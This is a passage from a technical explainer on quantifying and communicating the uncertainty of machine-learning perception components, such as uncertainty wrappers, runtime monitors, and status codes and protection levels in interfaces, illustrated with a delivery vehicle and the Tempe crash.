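The 99 per cent upper limit is the u at which this chance falls to 1 per cent. For a leaf without any errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.01. Suppose the delivery vehicle's tree has these leaves:

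| Leaf | Calibration cases | Errors | Observed rate | 99% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight, dry | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.46% |
| Daylight, rain | 1,000 | 3 | 0.3% | about 1.0% |
| Dusk, dry | 100 | 0 | 0% | 4.5% |

The detector made no errors in the decision-tree leaves for dry conditions, by day or at dusk, but the upper limit on its error rate is ten times as high at dusk because the team has a tenth of the data. The vehicle's error budget was based on an assumed miss rate of 1 pedestrian in 1,000. To support that figure at 99 per cent confidence, the team needs about 4,600 separate encounters in a leaf with no misses.

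The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. If a tree has 50 leaves and each limit has a 1 per cent chance of being too low, the team can expect, on average, one such leaf in every two trees it builds. Raising the confidence level to 99.9 per cent reduces this to one in every 20 trees but makes the limits higher.

### Adding the scope estimate

The leaf's limit applies only inside the operating domain. Let q be that limit and s the estimated chance that the vehicle is outside the domain. Nobody has measured the detector's error rate out there, so the cautious assumption is that every output is wrong. An output can then be right only if the vehicle is inside the domain and the detector makes no error:

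u = 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)

In daylight rain, q is 1.0 per cent. If s is 2 per cent, u is 3.0 per cent, mostly because of doubt about whether the vehicle is within the intended scope. If the vehicle has probably left that scope and s is 50 per cent, u is just over 50 per cent, however well the detector performs in rain.

The 99 per cent confidence covers q but not s. To estimate s, the wrapper can compare the vehicle's GPS position with fixed boundaries, or measure how closely current data resemble the development data. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) develops the second idea. It builds on SafeML, a method that stores recent inputs until there are enough to compare their statistical distribution with that of the training data.

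If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system can, for example, call in a human operator. The delivery vehicle would take ten seconds to store 100 pictures and would travel 100 metres in that time. Such a comparison can therefore detect a change in the weather, but not that the next pedestrian looks unusual.

There is little evidence for this part of the wrapper. Jöckel and colleagues did not build a scope model in their medical study, because all their data came from the intended scope. The wrapper's published results therefore mostly concern input quality.

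### Jumps at the boundaries

An uncertainty estimate from a decision tree can jump at the sharp boundaries between leaves. In an example from Gerber and colleagues, the estimated uncertainty is 16 per cent when a pedestrian is 11.450 metres away and 43 per cent at 11.451 metres. Both figures are statistically valid averages for their leaves, but a planner that acted on them would react to a millimetre of measurement noise.

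Gerber and colleagues tested five ways of smoothing these jumps on simulated street scenes, with about 1.2 million training cases. In a fuzzy tree, for example, a case can belong half to one branch and half to another, and its uncertainty is the weighted average of the leaves it reaches. All five smoothed the estimates, but they were harder to interpret and slower to run than a plain tree, and some aspects of accuracy got worse. Random forests, which average many ordinary trees, looked most promising on accuracy but smoothed the least. The plain tree is still reasonable if an assessor has to read it, as long as the planner does not respond abruptly to small changes.

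The choice of factors also affects how good the estimates are. Jöckel and colleagues tested wrappers on models that identify cell types in blood samples from 100 donors. Factors describing how densely the measurements clustered improved the estimates for some cell types. The additional factors did not help for B cells and T cells, which the models already classified very accurately.

### Using successive pictures

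The original wrapper estimates uncertainty for each picture separately, although a vehicle usually photographs the same object many times. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to sequences. The study used 1,307 series of pictures taken as a car approached German traffic signs, and added rain, darkness, haze, dirt, blur and other defects in realistic combinations based on weather records and street locations. A network classified each picture, and the current answer was the majority vote over the classifications so far.

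The wrapper adds four factors to the tree: the share of earlier answers that agree with the vote, the length of the series, the number of different answers in it, and the summed certainty of the answers that agree with the vote. Each leaf had to keep at least 200 calibration cases, and the limits held at 99.9 per cent confidence.

Over series of ten pictures, voting cut the error rate from 7.89 to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth picture. The researchers judged the uncertainty estimates by their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated chance of error and the outcome (1 for wrong, 0 for right), so lower is better. "Overconfidence" in the table is the part of the score that comes from understating uncertainty.

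| Answer | Uncertainty estimate | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single picture | Original wrapper | 0.0661 | 0.000007 |
| Vote | Original wrapper, latest picture | 0.0498 | 0.000039 |
| Vote | Product of all uncertainties | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Vote | Highest uncertainty so far | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote | Lowest uncertainty so far | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Vote | Time-series wrapper | 0.0356 | 0.0 |

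A baseline that always gives the overall error rate would score 0.0726 on single pictures and 0.0526 on votes. The original wrapper improved on the baseline by only 9 per cent, whereas the time-series wrapper improved on it by 32 per cent. Taking the highest uncertainty was so cautious that it scored worse than the baseline.

Multiplying the uncertainties for successive pictures produced by far the most overconfidence, because it treats their errors as independent, which they are not when, for example, dirt stays on the lens.

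The time-series wrapper gave its lowest uncertainty estimate, 0.72 per cent, to 65.9 per cent of cases. Even a leaf with no errors needs about 960 independent cases to support 0.72 per cent as an upper limit at 99.9 per cent confidence. The calibration pictures were not independent, because they came in runs of ten and showed only 392 original series, each under 28 sets of conditions. The stated confidence is therefore probably too high, although the test data showed no overconfidence.

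### What the two methods guarantee

Conformal prediction fixes the probability and lets the size of the answer vary. The wrapper keeps the model's single answer and lets the probability vary. Their guarantees differ in other ways as well:

| | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A set or interval that contains the truth with at least the chosen probability | An upper limit on the chance that this output is wrong |
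| Average over | All cases | Cases in the same leaf |
| Luck in the calibration data | Averaged out over possible calibration sets | Covered by the chosen confidence level |
| Assumption about new cases | Exchangeable with the calibration cases | Like the calibration cases in the same leaf, with a sound estimate of scope |

A change in the mix of conditions affects conformal intervals and uncertainty wrappers differently. Suppose conformal intervals for the delivery vehicle's distances cover the truth in 97 per cent of daylight cases and 77 per cent of dusk cases. If one case in ten is at dusk, overall coverage is 95 per cent, the promised level. In winter, four cases in ten might be at dusk, and coverage would fall to 89 per cent even though the detector and the dusk conditions are the same. A wrapper with separate leaves for daylight and dusk would keep valid limits in both, because the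 change only affects how often each leaf is used.

That advantage depends on how the tree groups cases into leaves, because the limit is still an average within each leaf. A leaf for "dusk, dry" includes both people in pale coats and people in black ones. If black coats become more common in winter, the limit can fail there too.

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For sets of answers, a combination of the two was best at adapting to the situation and at keeping coverage under specific conditions. A team can therefore choose a method based on whether the next component needs an interval for a distance or an error probability for a yes/no answer.

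### When conditions change

The main objection to all these estimates is that they fail when conditions change, which is when they are needed most. Unusual conditions cause more errors and have the fewest calibration cases. A wrapper built without data from freezing fog will assign such a scene to whichever leaf matches the rain and light readings, and return that leaf's limit.

Runtime monitors are the usual answer, but they cannot measure the error rate on the road because nobody is there to label the pictures. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, that monitors often track changes in the inputs or outputs as a stand-in for accuracy. That works for data drift, in which the inputs change, but concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes, is harder to detect. For example, if a town gives pedestrians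 priority at every kerb, people who used to wait will start to walk. The delivery vehicle's motion predictor would receive the same inputs as before but be wrong more often, and an input monitor would detect nothing unusual.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors by the threat they address:

- **Operating-domain monitors** check whether the system is where it was designed to work. They mostly apply explicit rules to sensor readings such as position, which makes them easier to verify and certify.
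- **Unfamiliar-input monitors** check whether the input differs from the training data, before the model processes it. (Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution.)
- **Model-limit monitors** look for signs of failure in the model's internal values or outputs. One sign is an object that appears in one picture, vanishes in the next and then returns.

A model may correctly process a picture unlike any in its training set and fail on an ordinary one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting errors. Dario and colleagues therefore restrict unfamiliar-input monitors to the input itself, because an alarm based on the model's internal values could mean either that the picture is unfamiliar or that the model has processed it incorrectly.

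### Monitors tested on runway pictures

Dario and colleagues tried one monitor of each type on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angles lay within a normal approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, irregularity), and rejected extreme values. The model-limit monitor recorded the network's last internal values for correct detections during training, enclosed them in boxes, and rejected detections whose values fell outside. Even in the training data, only 64 per cent of the 12,212 pictures lay inside the operating domain, and the researchers removed the rest before training.

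They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. A picture counted as wrong if the network missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there. Every column except the last gives a percentage of all pictures, and the last can be calculated from the others.

| Monitor | Wrong, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Correct, rejected | Share of rejected pictures that were wrong |
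|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Model limits | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they also rejected 31 per cent of all pictures although the network had them right. Among the pictures that all three monitors accepted, the network still got 18 per cent wrong. The last column gives the share of rejected pictures that the network got wrong. Rejecting pictures at random would give a share of about 20 per cent, since the network got 20.2 per cent of all pictures wrong. The operating-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors were barely better than that, and only the model-limit monitor was clearly better. This measure counts some proper rejections by the operating-domain monitor against it, because that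 monitor should reject a picture from outside the domain even if the network happens to be right, as nobody has shown that the network will be right next time.

The results changed when the researchers degraded the pictures with blur, fog, noise or excess brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82 per cent of pictures, and the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every picture. The model-limit monitor caught the network's errors on only 5 per cent of all pictures, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on. Dario and colleagues conclude that the unfamiliar-input monitor should run first and the model-limit monitor should then check the pictures that pass.

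When the damage was less extreme, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected too many correct outputs and accepted too many wrong ones. In the heaviest fog, the network was still right on 71 per cent of pictures, but the monitor rejected nearly all of them. Under medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 per cent, and the monitor accepted most of these errors. Even with the model-limit monitor added, 27.5 per cent of all pictures produced wrong outputs that passed both monitors.

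These monitors were deliberately simple, and more sophisticated ones may do better. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many good outputs for use in safety-critical systems. On this evidence, monitors resolve the objection for large, visible changes, provided that the system can operate without relying on the model whenever such changes occur. They work poorly for moderate changes and catch hardly any mistakes on ordinary pictures. The upper limits from calibration remain the better protection against those mistakes.

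### Counting failures by situation

Another response to changing conditions is to continue counting successes and failures after deployment. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose doing this with *CUBICS*, which divides the operating domain into situations, such as "rain, night", and keeps a separate failure estimate for each. The system can record the AI component's successes and failures while the component runs in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but does not control anything.

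Let r be the number of successes in a situation and f the number of failures. *CUBICS* computes

uncertainty = 2 / (r + f + 2)

expected success rate = r / (r + f + 2) + a × uncertainty

where a is the success rate that engineers would assume without any data, here 0.5. With no data the uncertainty is 1 and the expected rate is 0.5. As cases accumulate, the data outweigh the assumption. If the system cannot tell which situation it is in, it divides the evidence. A failure that happened with 80 per cent probability in rain and 20 per cent in dry weather adds 0.8 failures to the rain count and 0.2 to the dry one.

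Herd and colleagues applied this to a detector trained on a large collection of American driving pictures. They counted how many of the people in the test pictures it found:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
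| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The overall figure looks precise because it is based on nearly 25,000 cases, but it is badly wrong for fog at dawn or dusk. A wrapper that required 200 cases per leaf would have merged those 22 cases into a larger group, where they could no longer be distinguished. *CUBICS* keeps them separate and shows how little data there is.

However, its expected rate is not a safe limit. If the 22 cases were independent, the method used for the wrapper's leaves would put the true success rate at no less than 6 per cent and no more than 49 per cent, each at 99 per cent confidence. Even this small sample therefore points to a real weakness in fog. But several of the 22 people may have been in the same picture, which would widen the range. Raising the assumed rate a from 0.1 to 0.9 also moves the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but hardly changes the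 one for clear days. In the most extreme case, the only example is one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed, yet the expected success rate is 0.333. An engineer who wants a safety margin should use a lower confidence limit instead of the expected rate.

Herd and colleagues also tested what happens when the system misidentifies the situation. When they moved results from clear days into the fog count, the fog estimate quickly became too optimistic because it had so few cases of its own. The counts also keep old results indefinitely, so thousands of earlier successes can hide a new weakness after a software update or a change in traffic. The number of situations grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, most of which a delivery vehicle would rarely or never meet. Herd and colleagues suggest using the uncertain estimates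 to decide which situations to test next, or which to avoid driving in until they have been tested. Neither helps with a condition missing from the list, because its failures are counted under other situations.

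## Choosing what one component tells the next

An uncertainty estimate helps only if it reaches the component that must act on it. The wrapper may estimate a 1 per cent chance of a miss in daylight rain, but if the detector's messages can carry only positions, the tracker will treat every position as exact. The interface, the agreed content, format and meaning of what one component sends to another, is therefore a design decision of its own. The University of Oxford's *Uncertainty Propagation from Perception to Decision Making*, the outline of a research project that ran from 2021 to 2025, describes the usual practice in automated driving. When a component can measure its own uncertainty, the system uses the result to alert the passenger or start a safety procedure, but later components do not use it.

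*Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that might hold a confidence level for the position, motion and class of each relevant object, and another for the absence of "ghost" objects that do not exist. Rueß and Burton also want engineers to align the tolerances for uncertainty between components. If a tracker can handle distance errors of up to 1 metre and the detector's errors reach 2 metres at dusk, an interface specification that lists both figures would let engineers find the mismatch before anyone drives the vehicle.

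### The forms a message can take

| Form | Example | Cost | What the receiver can do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare value | 20 metres | One number | Treat it as exact | All doubt |
| Value with one confidence number | Person, 0.9 | One more number to calibrate | Apply its own threshold | What else the object might be |
| Probabilities for all classes | Person 0.6, cyclist 0.3, post 0.1 | One number per class | Add up the classes that matter to it | Errors of position, and objects of no listed class |
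| Covariance | 1 metre of error in distance, 0.2 metres sideways | n(n + 1)/2 numbers for n quantities | Give accurate readings more weight | Separate possibilities, rare large errors |
| Interval or set | 18.8 to 21.2 metres, 95 per cent coverage | Two numbers per quantity, or a list of classes | Plan for the worst value inside | How far off the other 5 per cent are |
| Validity flag | "Normal" or "failed" | One or two bits | Stop using the value | The size of the error |

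Sending a covariance takes little bandwidth. Suppose the tracker sends the planner 20 people ten times a second, each with a position and velocity in two dimensions. A covariance for those four quantities adds ten distinct numbers, so each person takes 14 numbers of 4 bytes. That comes to about 11 kilobytes a second, less data than one ordinary photograph. Calibration takes more work, because somebody has to show with labelled data that all ten numbers are right.

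A covariance gives how large the error in each quantity is and how much the errors move together, but it cannot represent two separate possibilities. If a child at the kerb will either wait or run 3 metres into the road, the average position is 1.5 metres into the road, which matches neither outcome. The Oxford project proposes passing on samples of possible outputs instead. Of 100 samples, 70 might show the child waiting and 30 the child running.

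The interface has to define what a confidence value means and for which kinds of scene that meaning holds. A 0.9 beside "person" could be a raw softmax score, a calibrated probability, or a lower limit on that probability that holds with 99 per cent confidence. A tracker built for calibrated probabilities would give the raw score too much weight and the lower limit too little.

Every message also needs the time of the measurement, the conditions under which its estimate is valid, and a distinct way to report "unknown". The conditions might be "within 25 metres, no fog, detector version 7". Areas as well as values need to be reportable as "unknown", because otherwise an empty list of obstacles can mean either that the road is clear or that steam is hiding it.

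### Status bits in aircraft and process plants

Aircraft equipment has long sent the condition of a reading along with the reading. ARINC's *Digital Information Transfer System (DITS), Part 1* (2019) describes its ARINC 429 standard as the most widely used data transfer method in aviation. According to AIM's *ARINC 429 Specification Tutorial* (2019), each message is a word of 32 bits, of which 8 form a label for the type of data, 19 hold the data and 2 hold a sign or a status. The meaning of those two bits depends on the type of data:

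| Bits | Binary numbers | Decimal-coded numbers | Discrete (on/off) data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Failure warning | Plus, north, right | Normal operation |
| 01 | No computed data | No computed data | No computed data |
| 10 | Functional test | Functional test | Functional test |
| 11 | Normal operation | Minus, south, left | Failure warning |

"Failure warning" means that a failure in the source could make its output unreliable. "No computed data" means that the output is unreliable for some other reason. In the delivery vehicle, a broken camera would trigger "failure warning", and dense fog would trigger "no computed data". The planner might slow down in both cases, but only the broken camera would need repair. "Functional test" means that the output is a test result, so the receiver should not treat it as a measurement.

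In the table, the code 00 is a failure warning for binary numbers but means normal operation for discrete data, so a receiver that mistakes a binary number for discrete data will read a failure warning as normal operation. If a programmer forgets to set the bits and they stay at zero, a binary number is marked as failed, but discrete data are marked as normal. A new interface should give "normal" a code that nobody can send by accident.

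OPC UA, a standard that process plants use to exchange data between industrial devices and software, attaches a status code to every value. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode*, two bits of the code grade a result as good, uncertain or bad. The fourth combination of the two bits is reserved, and receivers should treat it as bad. Receivers must always check the code before using a result, and must never use a bad one. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* also requires the sender to replace the value with null when the status indicates an error, so a receiver that skips the check still gets no value to use.

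Further bits give the reason for the grade. In the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, the reasons for "uncertain" include reduced sensor accuracy, a manually overwritten value, and a value derived from fewer good sources than required. Another bit signals that the meaning of the data has changed, for example because the engineering units are different. Receivers should then stop processing the value until they have reread its description. AI components need the same signal, since a score of 0.8 may mean something else after retraining.

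OPC UA's "uncertain" status does not indicate the size of the possible error. A thermometer reading with that status could be wrong by a tenth of a degree or by ten degrees. A server that does not support status information must report "good", so "good" can mean either that the source passed its checks or that there were none. That default would be dangerous for an AI component, so a detector without an uncertainty estimate should report its uncertainty as unknown.

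### Old data that looks new

OPC UA distinguishes two timestamps for a value. The source timestamp comes from the value's origin, and every server that forwards the value must leave that timestamp unchanged. The server timestamp is the time at which a server received the value or last had evidence that it was accurate. In the standard's example, a device sent a value three minutes ago and has checked it every half second since. If the connection is good and no new value arrives, the value has not changed, so the server keeps updating its own timestamp.

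That reasoning fails when the connection is lost. A server that loses contact with the source can keep supplying the last good value, with an "uncertain" code for this case. The value's timestamp is then only the time of the last connection check, and according to the standard, the time the value was last verified is no longer available. A receiver that checked only for a recent timestamp could mistake an hour-old temperature for a current one.

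A freshness limit depends on how fast the situation can change. Suppose the delivery vehicle travels at 10 metres per second and its detector finds people reliably up to 20 metres away. The vehicle needs 15 metres to stop, including the distance it covers in the half second between picture and braking. The remaining 5 metres allow another half second, so braking must begin within one second of the picture. If planning and sending the command take 0.2 seconds, the planner must reject any list based on a picture more than 0.8 seconds old.

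Younger lists also need a correction for age. In half a second the vehicle travels 5 metres, which it can calculate and subtract. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres a second may have moved 0.75 metres in any direction, so the position uncertainty has to include that distance.

All of this depends on which moment the timestamp records. If the detector timestamps each list when it sends it, a frozen camera will cause it to send lists based on an old picture with new times. The camera should therefore set the timestamp when it takes the picture. Some faults will still go undetected, such as a camera that keeps putting new times on the same stored image. Catching these requires comparing successive pictures.

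### Protection levels in satellite navigation

Satellite navigation has the most exact interface of this kind, because its terms connect an uncertainty estimate to a decision. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) sets out four of them:

- **Alert limit:** the largest position error that an operation can tolerate without an alert.
- **Integrity risk:** the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit.
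- **Protection level:** a bound on the current error, computed so that the true error exceeds it with at most the target integrity risk.
- **Time to alert:** the longest permitted delay between the error going out of tolerance and the alarm.

An aircraft in flight cannot know its true position error. The receiver therefore compares the protection level with the alert limit, and if the protection level is larger, the system counts as unavailable for that operation. In *The SBAS Integrity Concept Standardised by ICAO*, Roturier, Chatre and Ventura-Traveset (2006) give the limits for systems in which ground stations check and correct the satellite signals:

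| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Time to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| En route, least demanding | 4 nautical miles | None | 5 minutes |
| Non-precision approach | 0.3 nautical miles | None | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type I | 40 metres | 50 metres | 10 seconds |
| Approach with vertical guidance, type II | 40 metres | 20 metres | 6 seconds |
| Category I precision approach | 40 metres | 10 to 15 metres | 6 seconds |

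The receiver computes the vertical protection level as

VPL = K · √( Σ Sᵢ² σᵢ² )

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of the error in the measured distance to satellite i, and Sᵢ is how strongly that error affects the computed height. K scales the result to the permitted risk, and is 5.33 for a risk of 1 in 10 million. If the square root comes to 3 metres, the protection level is 16 metres, which is good enough for a type II approach but not a Category I approach. Accuracy in aviation is usually stated at 95 per cent, which for the same data would be about 6 metres. A field labelled "accuracy" without a stated probability could hold either figure.

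The division of labour between the ground system and the receiver is also worth copying. The ground system broadcasts the information it has about the errors. The receiver combines this with its own errors and the satellite geometry, then applies the limit for the aircraft's current operation. The ground system can therefore send the same information whatever operation the pilot is planning.

K depends on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Roturier and colleagues note that real errors may have different tails or a different centre, and that there may not be enough data to check. The international expert panel found no general solution and left each system's designer to supply variances that meet the integrity requirement. The formula covers only noise; separate monitors on the ground check for faulty satellites and mark the worst "don't use".

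### A protection level for a neural network

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a landing camera and accounts for undetected faults. A neural network finds known points in the picture, such as the four corners of a runway, and gives each a pixel position and an uncertainty. A solver then computes the six unknowns that make up the aircraft's position and orientation. Four corners supply eight coordinates, two more than the solver needs, so the corners can be checked against each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) introduced this check. The check works because no physically plausible position and orientation fits both the correct corners and a wrong one, provided the stated uncertainties are well calibrated.

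Some errors pass the check. If all four corners shift exactly as they would if the aircraft were 5 metres lower, they agree perfectly and the computed height is wrong. If any such combination of faults were possible, the protection level would have to be infinite. Engineers therefore list the fault hypotheses H that they consider possible, such as "one corner is wrong", and give each a probability. The protection level is the smallest ℓ for which

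Σ P(H) · P( error > ℓ and the check passes | H ) ≤ I − P(unmonitored)

where I is the total permitted risk and the last term covers rare combinations that nobody checks for. Bruvik and colleagues point out that a covariance or a conformal set is not a protection level, because neither divides the permitted risk among possible faults or leads to a decision at an alert limit.

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner can tolerate a distance error of up to 3 metres at full speed, with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a larger error. If errors are normally distributed, K is 3.89. A standard deviation of 0.5 metres then gives a protection level of 1.9 metres, which is acceptable. At dusk the standard deviation might be 1 metre and the protection level 3.9 metres, so the distance estimate would be unusable at full speed.

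The normal distribution is harder to justify here than for satellites. The team would need about 46,000 independent distances with no error beyond the bound to confirm the 1 in 10,000 figure by counting, at 99 per cent confidence. The probabilities of the fault hypotheses are even harder to obtain, because glare can displace several points together. A protection level also covers only people on the list, so the message must also include a separate estimate of the chance that someone is missing from it.

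### Formats for robots and road vehicles

ROS, a widely used software framework for robots, has standard messages with fields for covariances. Its *Imu* message carries three quantities from an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, and each quantity has a covariance matrix of nine numbers. A matrix of zeros means the covariance is unknown, and −1 in the first place means there is no estimate of the quantity. Open Robotics' *REP 0145* sets the same convention for the drivers that produce these messages.

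In ordinary mathematics, a variance of zero means perfect certainty. Suppose a program averages two distance readings, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. One reading is 20 metres with a variance of 0.25, and the other is 22 metres with an unknown variance, sent as 0. The second reading gets infinite weight, and the program either crashes or reports 22 metres as certain. The −1 is also easy to misuse. In the forum question *Example for sensor_msgs/Imu covariance matrix*, a developer without covariances put −1 in the first place of all three matrices and saw no problem when publishing the messages. Under the message definition, receivers should have ignored all three estimates. A separate status field would avoid both mistakes, because no program could use it as a variance.

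For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 23150 specifies the logical interface between sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and the unit that fuses their data. It covers data at the level of finished objects, features and individual detections, but not raw data. The choice of level matters for uncertainty because, at the object level, the sensor's own software has already grouped the reflections and discarded some as noise, and the fusion unit cannot undo either step.

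The collective perception service, which the European standards body ETSI specified in 2023, lets vehicles and roadside stations exchange lists of the objects they perceive. For each object, the sender gives the measurement time and the accuracy of the coordinates, by default at 95 per cent confidence. "Out of range" and "unavailable" have their own codes, so a receiver cannot mistake an unknown accuracy for a perfect one. The sender can also describe the regions that its sensors perceive, which helps a receiver distinguish an empty stretch of road from one that no sensor covered.

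In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), vehicles exchange short texts. Each vehicle broadcasts its position and velocity, then selects partners within 50 metres that are heading towards its own next goal. These partners send it their detections with calibrated uncertainties. When two vehicles detect the same object, the receiver keeps the more confident detection. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, chooses the manoeuvre. The driving score in these simulated tests combines progress, obedience to traffic rules and comfort.

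| Communication | Driving score | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | – |
| Text from all vehicles, not fused | 52.4% | 89 KB |
| Text from all vehicles, fused | 78.8% | 89 KB |
| Text and images | 69.5% | 33,600 KB |
| Text from selected vehicles, fused | 80.3% | 33 KB |

Most of the improvement came from fusing the messages by their uncertainty. Selecting partners cut the data by 63 per cent but added only 1.5 points to the score. Images made driving worse, probably because the model mixed up the views.

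Sending a message and choosing a manoeuvre took about 1.5 seconds, in which the delivery vehicle would cover 15 metres, its entire stopping distance. Such messages could warn it of a hazard around the corner but would be too slow to trigger emergency braking. Keeping the more confident view also means that an overconfident sender's view prevails. One of Bhatt and colleagues' example messages reads "pedestrian entering crosswalk at 3 m, speed 1.2 m/s". It omits the time, the uncertainty and the point from which the 3 metres are measured. Free text makes such omissions easy, whereas a format that required these fields would reject the message.

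### Decisions hidden in the sender

Suppose the detector assigns a shape at the roadside a probability of 0.40 of being a post, 0.35 of being a pedestrian and 0.25 of being a cyclist. If it sends only the top class, the planner receives "post", even though there is a 60 per cent chance that the shape is a person. Sending the full list adds two numbers to the message.

A threshold in the sender does similar damage. Many detectors drop every candidate scoring below, say, 0.5. If a man under an umbrella scores 0.45, 0.40 and 0.48 in three successive pictures, the tracker receives none of these detections and cannot use the fact that they recur in the same place. The right threshold also depends on the use. Easing off the accelerator may be sensible at a probability of 0.2, but full braking only at 0.9. The detector should therefore send weak candidates with their probabilities, down to a low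 floor stated in the interface, and each receiver should apply its own threshold, as a satellite navigation receiver does.

Programming languages can partly enforce the passing of uncertainty between components. *Uncertain<T>* (Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley, 2014) proposed a data type whose variables hold a probability distribution instead of a single number. Arithmetic on these variables produces new distributions. Suppose a sensor estimates that a person is 16 metres away, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 metre. The test "distance below 15 metres" would be false if the program stored only the number 16, but the new type gives it a 16 per cent probability of being true. The programmer can specify how much evidence the program needs before it acts. The type computes distributions by sampling, which takes processor time, and it cannot correct an inaccurate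 input distribution.

### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 70 kilometres an hour, so it was then some 110 metres away, and brakes like the delivery vehicle's would have stopped it in about 40 metres.

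The software first classified her as a vehicle, then as "other", and kept switching between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It sometimes predicted that she would stand still and sometimes that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when it was too late to stop.

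Her positions alone would have shown that she was crossing. If an object is 6.0, 5.3 and 4.6 metres to the side of a car's path at half-second intervals, it is approaching the path at 1.4 metres a second and will reach it in a little over three seconds, whatever its class. A single position gives no speed, so every reset removed the evidence that she was crossing. The interface should carry an object's identity and history separately from its class, and a change of class should alter only the probabilities. The loss of history was one cause among several. The Board named the operator's failure to watch the road, because of a mobile phone, as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

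### Strict and tolerant receivers

Interfaces also have to specify what happens when a message breaks the rules. An early internet maxim, which Jon Postel wrote into a 1980 specification, was to be conservative in what you send and liberal in what you accept. This helped independently written programs work together, but Thomson and Schinazi (2023) argue in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, that tolerance hides faults. If receivers quietly repair a malformed message, the sender's programmers never learn of the mistake. Other programs come to depend on the mistake, and every new receiver has to repeat the repair. Thomson and Schinazi recommend reporting errors visibly and keeping the specification up to date.

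If a software update accidentally removed the covariances from the messages sent by the delivery vehicle's detector, a tolerant tracker would fill in its usual value of half a metre, and the vehicle could drive for months with a made-up uncertainty. A strict tracker would reject the first message, revealing the fault within a second. But rejecting the detector's list in traffic would leave the vehicle without its view of the road, which is far more serious than a web browser refusing to display a page.

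A receiver can refuse to guess what a faulty message means and still respond safely, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The receiver should treat the message as "unknown", log the fault, and let the vehicle follow its planned response to missing data. OPC UA takes this approach with its reserved status code, requiring a receiver that receives an undefined code to treat the value as bad.

### Writing the interface down

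Engineers normally record such agreements in an interface control document, which lists a component's data structures, protocols, power supply and the environmental conditions it can tolerate. In *Towards an Interface Description Template for Reusing AI-enabled Systems*, Shadab and Salado (2020) find this insufficient for AI components. They add the content of a model card, a short document that states what a model is for, which data its developers used, and how well it performs under different conditions. They also want the interface document to cover the model's sensitivity to change, how other components filter its inputs, and the verification methods used. They present the template as unfinished, and some of its headings, such as "degree of flexibility in solution space", are too abstract for an engineer to fill in.

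A more concrete version for the messages from the delivery vehicle's detector to its tracker could look like this:

| Field | Content | If it is missing or invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the camera took the picture | Reject the list |
| Area seen | Parts of the road that the picture shows clearly | Treat the whole area as hidden |
| Position | Distance and direction, with covariance | Keep the object, position unknown |
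| Class | Probabilities for all classes, including "none of these" | Treat the object as a person |
| Chance of a miss | The wrapper's upper limit for the present conditions | Assume a miss is certain |
| Version | The detector version that the team calibrated | Treat all uncertainty estimates as unknown |
| Status | Normal, degraded, failed or test | Treat as failed |

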